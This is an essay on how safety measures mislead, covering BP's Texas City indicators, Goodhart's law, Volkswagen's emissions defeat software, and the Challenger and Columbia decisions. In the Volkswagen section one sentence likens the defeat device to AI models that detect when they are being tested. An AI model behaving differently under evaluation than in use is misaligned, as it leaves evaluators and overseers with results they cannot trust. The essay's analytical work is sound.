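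The two investigations differ on how far the budget was to blame. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's top managers had damaged process safety. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety to cut costs. Both found, however, that the injury rate was a misleading measure of process safety, and a company relying on it could have spent even a larger budget on the wrong hazard.

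### How little a good record proves

At a hypothetical refinery, someone slips and gets hurt once a month on average, and an explosion is expected once every 30 years. Management runs a campaign that halves the slips, so over five years the refinery has 30 instead of the expected 60. Chance alone would typically move a total of 60 by about eight either way (the square root of 60), so the improvement is almost certainly real.

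Suppose that over the same five years the refinery puts off so much maintenance that the explosion rate is three times as high, or one in ten years. If explosions occur independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of having none in *t* years is

*e*^(−*rt*)

At the original rate, the chance of five years without an explosion is *e*^(−5/30), or about 85 per cent. At the higher rate it is *e*^(−5/10), or about 61 per cent, so the neglected refinery will probably get through the five years without an explosion too. If a manager began by thinking the two rates equally likely, five years without an explosion would raise his confidence in the lower one only to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.61), or about 58 per cent.

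Even that small gain comes entirely from the absence of explosions. If slips and explosions have separate causes, 30 slips are just as likely at the neglected refinery as at the well-maintained one, so the injury record doesn't help distinguish them. If management paid for the slip campaign out of the maintenance budget, a falling injury rate could even count against the refinery, because it would be a sign that money was moving away from the alarms.

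Waiting longer would not help much. The manager would need about 90 years without an explosion to be 95 per cent confident, from that record alone, that the rate is no worse than one in 30 years. By then the refinery would have replaced its staff and most of its equipment several times, so the early years would be weak evidence about the current plant's risk.

The causes of workplace injuries and explosions partly overlap. The Baker Panel believed that most accidents of both kinds come from weaknesses in the systems a site uses to prevent them. A high injury rate may therefore be a reason to worry about explosions, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that a site is safe from them, because training, machine guards and protective equipment can prevent many injuries even if nobody tests the relief valves.

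### Leading and lagging indicators

Explosions are too rare for counting them to be a useful measure of safety, so specialists track more frequent events and conditions that have some connection with explosions. A lagging indicator records failures after they happen, such as injuries, leaks or alarms that did not work. A leading indicator records whether people are maintaining the safeguards, for instance the share of inspections that are overdue. The British safety regulator recommends using both kinds for each important safeguard. For a relief valve, this means checking whether staff tested it on time and whether it opened when it should have.

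Texas City had numbers of this kind, though they did not affect bonuses in the years just before the explosion.

| Texas City refinery | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks and other losses of containment | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Process safety action items closed | 95% | no figure given | 79% |

The leaks are the clearest warning. The count rose by 208 from 399, whereas chance would typically move it by about 20. Better recording might explain some of the rise, but a manager who saw the figure at the end of 2004 should at least have checked. The overdue inspections are harder to interpret. Their total had fallen a long way from 8,050 in 2000, which could have led a manager to conclude that the refinery was getting safer. The total concealed that, between 2003 and 2004, the number of storage tanks overdue for inspection rose from nine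 to 342 while the number of overdue safety valves fell by more than half.

These indicators can also become targets, which tends to make them less reliable as measures (Goodhart's law). The action items in the table were repairs and other corrections that came out of audits, hazard studies and investigations. BP removed their closure rate from its bonus formula in 2003, and the refinery's process safety manager said the rate had fallen since then. The bonus may have led staff to complete more of the work, or only to mark more of it complete. The closure rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, though the second would fit the Chemical Safety Board's finding that staff at Texas City signed off tasks they had not done.

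A maintenance department can game a closure rate without lying. Suppose it has 100 open items, of which 90 are new labels and missing signatures and 10 are repairs that require shutting down a unit. The department can reach BP's target of 90 per cent without doing any of the repairs.

An indicator can also look good because the rule it is measured against is too lax. BP's refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, reported no overdue inspections in six of the seven years to 2006. The Baker Panel doubted these figures because its consultants had found overdue vessels and pipes there, as well as relief valves that the refinery did not test often enough. A site that sets its testing interval too long can be up to date on every valve and still not know whether the valves work. The panel did not suggest that anyone at Cherry Point intended to deceive. Its consultants found the problem by examining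 a sample of the equipment and records, which is a reasonable check on any indicator that people have an interest in improving.

Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), goes further, arguing that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk in the major process accidents of recent decades. Yet she was a member of the Baker Panel, which called leaks an important indicator, and the Texas City count did rise in the two years before the explosion. Her objection still has some force there, because the disaster started with an overfilled tower, and no count of leaks would have directed anyone to the tower's level transmitter or to the trailers. Leak counts also don't show when to expect an accident. BP's refinery at Toledo, Ohio, recorded 99 leaks in 2005, more than five times as many as Carson, Cherry Point or Whiting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation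 Digest* (2025) mentions a fatal release at Toledo in 2022, but that was too long afterwards for the 2005 count to be considered a successful prediction.

In Leveson's alternative, engineers use the hazard analysis to list the assumptions that a design's safety depends on, then check whether they still hold. For the Texas City unit, the list might have included that operators draw liquid off while filling the tower, that the high-level alarm works, and that only people with work to do there are nearby during a start-up. All three were false on the day of the explosion. Such a list is specific to the plant and harder than a percentage to satisfy with easy work. But it can include only the assumptions somebody has thought to write down, and it does not give an executive a single number for comparing five refineries.

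### The cars that recognised the test

At Texas City people drew the wrong conclusion from a mostly accurate number, whereas Volkswagen arranged for regulators to get a number that would mislead them. The official American exhaust test took place in a laboratory, where a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds with the car's driven wheels on rollers. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed this test for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the lungs, but emitted far more of them on the road.

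The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected diesel cars sold in America to be cleaner than those sold in Europe, because American limits were stricter. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to check. They put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The results, published in 2014, showed a Volkswagen Jetta emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which was 0.07 grams a mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitting five to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed the laboratory test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the routes for the Volkswagens' results.

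Volkswagen first blamed the high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator then tested updated cars on the road and found that emissions were still too high. It also put a car back on the rollers and repeatedly ran one part of the official test sequence, and emissions rose as the run went on. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its diesel models for the next year, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test.

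According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the federal limits, the software detected laboratory tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory test, the speeds follow a published pattern and nobody turns the wheel. When the inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Running the controls fully used more fuel in some models and more of a cleaning fluid in others. Volkswagen said some 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

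Volkswagen falsified the measure by altering the car instead of the number. Every laboratory reading was correct, because the car really was that clean during the test. In that respect the case resembles that of the operator who drained his tank before noon. But Volkswagen presented the readings to regulators as evidence about cars in normal use, and hid the software that made the cars pollute more on the road than in the test.

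When a car can detect an emissions test, the result shows only how the car behaves during the test. Averaging 100 repeated tests makes the random error about ten times smaller, which gives the regulator a very precise figure for emissions in the laboratory, but it does not reduce the difference between the laboratory and the road. Evaluators face the same problem with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

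The fixed sequence of speeds made the test fair, because any laboratory could repeat it and every manufacturer faced the same task, but it also made the test easy for software to recognise. On a road, traffic, hills and weather change the result, so a manufacturer can more easily dispute a failure. California's repeated sequence was a useful compromise because it kept controlled laboratory conditions but departed from the pattern the software was programmed to recognise. Regulators can also inspect the software if they can obtain and understand it.

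From September 2017, the European Union required new types of car to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test. At first, they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. The EU later reduced this to 1.43 times, leaving a margin because portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment.

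## Warnings that come to be accepted as normal

BP's managers discounted warnings about Texas City because its injury rate looked good. At NASA, the warnings came from inspections of used hardware. After almost every space shuttle flight, engineers recovered the booster rockets, took them apart and looked at the rubber seals. Hot gas had damaged some of them. The engineers measured the damage, reported it and discussed it with managers, and year after year NASA reviewed the problem and decided that the next flight could go ahead. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed in the right-hand booster of the shuttle Challenger, and all seven people on board died.

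In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from the design as normal. It starts when a part behaves in a way its designers did not expect. Engineers analyse the anomaly, find a plausible cause and judge that enough safety margin remains. An official review agrees, and the judgement becomes a precedent. When a larger or different anomaly appears, reviewers compare it with what they have already accepted rather than with the design.

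Small steps of this kind add up. Suppose a design allows 1 millimetre of wear, and at each review the reviewers accept up to 10 per cent more than the worst wear they have accepted before. After eight reviews they could be accepting about 2.1 millimetres (1.1⁸), more than twice the design limit, without ever having approved an increase of more than 10 per cent.

Normalizing a warning is different from rule-breaking, concealment and recklessness, though all of them can lead to the same accident. The Walkerton operators skipped a required test and hid it by inventing the results. People who normalize an anomaly usually record it, and they often follow an official procedure for accepting it. They have also come to believe that the danger is small, whereas a reckless manager knows it is serious and goes ahead anyway. Stricter enforcement may deter someone who falsifies a log, but it does little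 to change what people do when they think they are already complying.

### The joint and its seals

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Workers at the launch site connected the cases at field joints, where the rim of one case fitted into a slot in the next. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint, a primary ring to hold in the burning gas and a backup in case it failed. Putty shielded both rings from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

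In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its firing pressure. The company's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the joint, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches. If it opened far enough, the backup ring would have nothing to press against. Thiokol did not think the test proved a serious problem. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, thought leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He drafted further objections in 1978 and 1979, which his branch chief signed, but the Commission found no reply to them.

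In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although, according to the same document, nobody knew whether the backup ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. Marshall corrected the classification in December 1982 to recognise that a leak past the primary ring alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, but headquarters waived that requirement for the joint in March 1983. Even then, several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

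### What the recovered boosters showed

Four flights mark the main stages in the acceptance of O-ring damage. The nozzle joint, which connected the booster's case to its exhaust nozzle, had a similar pair of O-rings.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inches | Did not discuss it at the readiness review for the next flight |
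| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted it, because analysis gave a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings of two field joints, and heat damage to a backup ring | Accepted it, citing the review that followed 41-B |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded by 0.032 inches | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |

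The review after 51-C shows how a precedent could replace an analysis. 51-C had been the coldest flight so far, and an 18-page briefing at Marshall included a warning that low temperature made leaks more likely. The one-page version for NASA's top-level review did not mention temperature, and it justified the risk by citing its acceptance a year earlier.

The O-ring damage progressed less regularly than the wear in the invented example. The deepest erosion in any field joint was on STS-2, the first flight to have any, but the kind of damage grew worse on later flights. At first gas scarred a ring that had already sealed. Later it got past rings before they sealed, and on 51-B a primary ring did not seal at all. The damage on 51-B exceeded the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches. It also undermined the argument for flying, because that prediction applied only to a ring that sealed.

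NASA had a partial explanation for the erosion, and its response probably made the problem worse. Before a flight, workers tested the rings by pumping air between them. At low pressure the test was unreliable, because the putty could hold the air in and hide a faulty ring. High pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas came through the holes in jets. NASA chose the higher pressure. In the Commission's flight-by-flight record, field joints were damaged on one of the eight flights with recovered boosters before NASA raised the pressure for all field joints, and on six of the 15 flights afterwards. Engineers at both organisations knew about this trade-off.

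### A launch constraint waived six times

In June 1985, Thiokol took apart the damaged nozzle joint from 51-B. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, the constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights between then and Challenger's final flight. He testified that he had waived it for that flight too, but the Commission found no record of that waiver.

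Mulloy's reason was that workers had tested the faulty joint at too low a pressure, and that the higher pressure would expose any ring that could not seal. This was a fair explanation of one failure, but it did not answer a question from Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission. She asked him at the hearings why he still trusted the same kind of erosion analysis for the field joints if it had been wrong for the nozzle joint. He had put no constraint on the field joints, and one of them failed on Challenger.

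Some of Thiokol's engineers had stopped accepting the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned the company's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. Tests that year had also shown that the rubber sprang back more slowly when cold. When engineers pulled the metal surfaces apart at about the rate of a real joint, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with them. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol set up a task force in August. By October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, had begun a report with the word "HELP!" and complained in it of constant delays.

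In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the open O-ring problems, although nobody had yet fixed the joint. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the justification, told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called this a clerical error, and said it was why the constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review.

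### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters expected the air to be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah began reviewing their charts by telephone with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Boisjoly argued that a cold, hard ring would fill the gap more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. By the time the primary ring failed, the joint might have opened too far for the backup to seal. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

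The managers at Marshall and at the launch site challenged the contractor's advice against launching. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the seals on a flight at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Mulloy objected to inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and said the rule might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice.

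Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went on objecting until they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision. When the call resumed, one of them, Joe Kilminster, said the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked for other views, and nobody on the line disagreed.

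According to the Commission's chronology, the managers relied on two arguments. The first was that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal. The second was that the backup ring would be in position if the primary did not seal. The tests behind the first argument had used rings with 0.125 inches cut away, which is about 2.4 times the worst erosion in a field joint but less than the nozzle ring on 51-B had lost. Mulloy said the tests of damaged rings were done at ordinary temperatures. NASA also had two tests at 30°F in which a ring appeared to work, but they used a test device, not a real joint.

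### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether those who want to proceed must show that it is safe, or those who want to stop must show that it is not. In NASA's readiness reviews, the contractor normally had to show that the hardware was ready. Lund told the Commission that on the evening of the call "the roles kind of switched", and Thiokol's staff tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. He said he recognised the change only several days later. Boisjoly described the call in the same way.

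Reversing the burden of proof can change the decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose everyone on the call would accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle, and the evidence is consistent with anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. Neither side can show whether the risk is acceptable, so the shuttle stays on the ground if the people who want to launch must prove that it is, and flies if the people who want to wait must prove that it isn't.

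Thiokol's engineers faced an even harder task if they had to prove that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get more data on cold O-rings, and the lack of those data now weakened the engineers' case.

Nobody announced that the rule had changed, and not all the managers involved accepted that it had. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, but Hardy's statement that he would not go against the contractor partly supports them. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its first recommendation.

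### The flights that managers left out

On the earlier flights, field joint damage was more common at lower temperatures, but this pattern is visible only when the flights without damage are included. According to the Commission, the managers compared only flights with damage. There were seven of these, with joint temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those figures alone suggest that temperature hardly mattered, since damage occurred in both cool and warm weather.

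| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

The Commission counted 20 warm flights, but one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect it. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

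(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20)

or about 1 in 250. All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure, which might explain part of the pattern. But among the 15 flights after that change, the same calculation still gives 1 in 91.

Anyone who did not separate field joints from nozzle joints could also easily miss the pattern. When both kinds are counted, 10 of the 19 warm flights had damage, which makes the contrast with the cold flights much weaker. The figures did show that the 75°F flight was a poor reason to dismiss the cold, but nobody could use them to estimate how likely a joint was to fail at 31°F. The Commission gives that as the joint temperature for Challenger, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

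### Rasmussen's model of drift

NASA and Thiokol reviewed the O-rings many times, but practice can also become more dangerous without any review. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation fails financially, beyond another the staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

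People have many ways to do a job within the limits set by cost, workload and safety, and they keep trying small variations. Managers press for lower costs to avoid financial failure, while workers look for easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to push practice towards the safety limit, a slow movement that safety researchers call drift. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

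Backup defences can hide how far practice has drifted. Someone who skips one precaution in a well-protected plant usually sees no effect, because the others still work. How much one department can safely skip therefore depends on what other departments have skipped. It may not know what they have skipped, so people may discover the safe limit only after exceeding it.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability, while time pressure and an unsuitable berth had changed how the crew worked. Different people had made these decisions at different times to save money or effort, and none of them was likely to see how the decisions combined.

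Challenger fits this model only in part. Cost and effort did create pressure. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 largely because its bid was cheap, and closing the O-ring problem would have spared people a review before every flight. But the joint had been faulty from the start, so people's judgement of how much damage they could tolerate shifted, rather than practice drifting away from a safe design. The model also cannot be used to calculate how fast an organisation is drifting or how far it has left to go. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always find a path that leads to it.

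Rasmussen would rather make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it than widen safety margins, which he expects to shrink again as people adapt to them. For the O-rings, this would have meant testing complete joints at lower and lower temperatures until they leaked. In 1980 a review committee asked NASA for full-scale firings at propellant temperatures between 40 and 90°F, but NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough.

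### Three explanations of the launch

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials with the final say did not know about the constraint, the waivers or the previous evening's objections. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F limit. His testimony is important evidence, although such a claim is easy to make after an accident.

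Poor communication cannot be the whole explanation, because headquarters had some of the information. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed officials there on every known case of O-ring erosion and advised them that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the flights continued.

That episode favours Vaughan's explanation. She had expected to find misconduct. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes choosing the three most controversial alleged rule violations for close study. She told Times Higher Education that they were "completely consistent with NASA rules" and that the Commission had been mistaken. In her account, engineers and managers together developed a view of the joint that let them carry on despite the evidence. Vaughan later described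 a similar process before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

The testimony supports much of this. Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying under normal conditions, by which he meant conditions within the range of earlier flights. The 53°F limit came from the same thinking, since it was the lowest temperature at which NASA had launched without losing a shuttle. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued instead that the motor was supposed to be qualified only down to 40°F and that nobody should launch below that. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F.

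Vaughan's claim about the rules seems too broad if it covers the launch constraint. NASA required Marshall to report such constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that managers at that level apparently did not know of this one. Normalization also explains the years before the launch better than the evening before it, when Thiokol's engineers refused to treat earlier flights as grounds for this launch and their own managers overruled them.

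The remaining explanation is that the engineers presented their case badly. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued that their charts had hidden the link between cold and damage. Boisjoly and others rejected this. The charts were incomplete, because neither NASA nor Thiokol had carefully analyzed the whole flight history. But Mulloy and Hardy both testified that they had understood the recommendation not to launch below 53°F; they disputed the reasoning behind it. A complete chart would have strengthened the engineers' case, though perhaps not enough to meet a demand for proof, since all four cold flights with damaged seals had returned safely.

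## Bad news that is lost on its way up

The officials who gave final approval for Challenger's launch did not know about the argument over cold seals the evening before. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, wondered whether the seals were a special case or whether bad news generally failed to reach NASA's senior managers. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's findings, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones.

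If the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could have launched daily for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, had counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The shuttle's record supports the engineers, since NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 31 per cent if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

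Feynman (1987) also described asking three engineers and their manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center to write down the chance that the main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100 per cent confident, then "minus epsilon", and finally put epsilon at 1 in 100,000. Four people are a very small sample, and engineers at the engines' manufacturer estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000.

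### What five levels can do to a warning

Nobody traced how the risk estimate changed between the engineers and the top of NASA, but no single person need have changed it very much. If a report passes through five levels of management, and the managers at each level cut the estimated risk to a quarter, an estimate of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 102,400. The total reduction is 4⁵, or 1,024, which is about the gap that Feynman found.

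A warning may also disappear altogether. If each of five managers independently passes it on with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two-thirds of warnings are lost. If the managers all drop the same kind of warning and pass on everything else, 80 per cent of warnings get through, but the people at the top never hear about that kind of problem.

Summarising can weaken a report even when nobody means to hide anything. Suppose the operator of the toxic liquid tank writes that the gauge stuck twice last week and that he does not know how close the tank came to overflowing. The shift manager's log has one line for each instrument, so he writes that the gauge sticks occasionally and needs repair. The plant manager reports that three instruments need repair, and head office receives a chart showing 98 per cent of instruments in working order. All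 these statements are true, but the first summary left out the possible overflow because the log had no place for the operator's uncertainty, which was the most important part of his report.

People also soften reports to please a superior. Feynman thought NASA had exaggerated to Congress how cheap the shuttle would be and how often it could fly, so its leaders preferred not to hear about problems that contradicted those claims. He admitted that many people had told him this theory was wrong. Fear of blame also leads people to soften or withhold reports, especially about faults they may have caused. The manager at Walkerton, for example, concealed that a well was running without a chlorinator, a fault he had caused.

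Some reports fail because they arrive in the wrong form. An organisation may act only on requests that come from a particular office or cite a particular requirement, and an engineer with an unproved worry often can't meet either condition. The people receiving the report may also lack the knowledge to judge it. In her book on Challenger, Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure hides information from people who need it, even when nobody intends it to. Specialists understand their own part of the system and rely on other specialists for the rest. Sending everyone more documents helps little, because few people have the time or training to understand them all. All of these problems appeared in NASA's next fatal shuttle accident.

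### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

The shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing near its front edge, where panels of heat-resistant reinforced carbon-carbon protected the structure. According to NASA (2013), the foam was roughly 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide, and was moving at more than 400 miles an hour relative to the shuttle. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February. The shuttle broke up, and all seven people on board died.

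The group that reviewed launch film noticed the strike the next day. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), none of the cameras gave a clear view of the impact, partly because one was out of focus. The group's chairman asked a senior shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit. On 21 January, a manager at the main contractor enquired separately by telephone on behalf of engineers on the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike. That afternoon Rodney Rocha, one of the team's two leaders, e-mailed a third request, asking whether they could "petition (beg)" another agency for help.

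Hale and another manager, Lambert Austin, contacted the Defense Department, which began looking for a way to take the pictures. But on the morning of 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. They did not, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of Hale's call. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, and later said she had not known that its members wanted the pictures.

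The team had little contact with the managers running the mission, so it had sent Rocha's request through the engineering department. The managers therefore saw it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed. When the engineers heard that they had to show a "mandatory need", most did not know what the phrase meant. They wanted pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before they could get the pictures. This was the same reversal of the burden of proof as before Challenger's launch.

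Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed it to a colleague instead of sending it. He later said he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. The next day a member of the flight operations staff offered to try to get the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he thought the managers would not change their minds without definite evidence. Other team members told the Board that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from colleagues and managers.

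Ham and her colleagues made others use formal channels but relied on informal ones themselves. They trusted Calvin Schomburg, an engineer who told them early on that the strike was only a maintenance problem. He was an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but not on the carbon panels. Ham also worried that turning Columbia to photograph the wing would interrupt its experiments. The people in the mission's chain of command lacked the security clearance to know how good the military pictures could be, and they didn't try to find out.

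### How the uncertainty disappeared

While the requests were moving through NASA, Boeing engineers used a mathematical model called Crater to estimate the damage. Engineers had checked Crater against tests with debris no larger than three cubic inches. The piece of foam was an estimated 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. The engineer who ran the model had used it only twice before. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, but the team discounted this result because the model had overestimated damage in tests and did not include the stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

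At 7 a.m. on 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room. So many engineers came that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later McCormack summarised the findings aloud to Ham's team, without the slides.

| Stage | What it contained |
|---|---|
| First result from the model | Damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles |
| Engineers' briefing at 7 a.m. | No safety problem found, but great uncertainty about where the foam hit and whether the model was suitable |
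| McCormack's summary at 8 a.m. | Possibly significant tile damage, no sign that heat would burn through, and "a lot of uncertainty" |
| Ham's restatement in the meeting | No danger to this flight, perhaps some tiles to replace after landing |
| Official minutes | No mention of the foam strike |

Ham heard the conclusion the engineers had reached. Three days later, a group of engineers that included Rocha agreed that there was no safety problem, though most of them still wanted the pictures. But Ham did not learn how little the team knew, and she did not ask. The briefing also concentrated on tiles. An analysis based on tests with ice had suggested that an impact at more than 15 degrees could penetrate a carbon panel, and on one possible path the foam would have hit at 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam, being less dense than ice, would not get through, but nobody examined that assumption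 in the briefing or the meeting.

The Board criticised the engineers' slides for playing down the main assumptions and uncertainties. Edward Tufte, a specialist in displaying data, pointed to a slide with a reassuring title about how conservative the test data were. The fact that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests appeared in the slide's last and least prominent line. The slides were poor communication, but they cannot explain what Ham's team believed, because McCormack did not show them to the team. The engineers also explained the size problem aloud to the people in the room.

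The managers did receive one clear warning. On 22 January, Ham asked by e-mail whether they could say that foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" and named the carbon panels among the critical areas. Schomburg also acknowledged that a large enough piece could destroy the shuttle, although he expected only a gouge in two or three tiles. The managers knew that a foam strike could be fatal, but they discounted the possibility that this one had done fatal damage. They had seen foam damage on many flights and had come to treat it as normal. When foam came off the same part of the tank in October 2002, they let flights continue before anyone had explained the foam loss. Ham called the justification for that decision "lousy", but she did so in connection with the next launch, which she was helping to manage.

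She also believed that little could be done about serious damage. NASA tested that belief only after the accident, in a study for the Board, which concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been challenging but feasible. Working around the clock, NASA might have launched Atlantis by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin. For that, managers needed to be certain of the damage before the seventh day of the flight, which was the day they cancelled the pictures. Only the first of the three requests, made on the second day, had left much time. Even then the pictures might not have been clear enough, and the study assumed that the crew would have to inspect the damage on a spacewalk to be certain.

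### Why the reforms after Challenger were not enough

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joints and set up a headquarters safety office outside the shuttle programme. But it did not treat falling foam as the same kind of problem as the joint seals. During the Challenger investigation, the shuttle programme manager had described the handling of foam damage as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

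The new safety office offered another route upward. Mike Card, one of its managers, discussed the pictures with two other safety officials on 22 January. One said he had been told that the strike was within NASA's past experience. The other, Bryan O'Connor, the agency's most senior safety official, left the decision to the shuttle's managers. A week later Card raised an offer of military help with the head of space flight, who accepted it only if taking the pictures did not interfere with other work, because Ham's team had found no safety problem. Nobody took any pictures. The matter had reached the top of NASA twice by a separate route, but the officials there relied on the shuttle managers' judgement, which the pictures might have corrected.

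Shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003). The mission managers also neglected some rules that might have helped. They were supposed to meet every day but met only five times in 16 days, and they never gave the Debris Assessment Team the official status that would have put the managers in charge of its work.

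Schedule pressure had returned too. NASA wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, a deadline that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called artificial. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. Senior officials denied that the pressure was excessive, but many in the workforce disagreed, and the board found their account more convincing. It concluded only that the deadline may have affected decisions about the foam.

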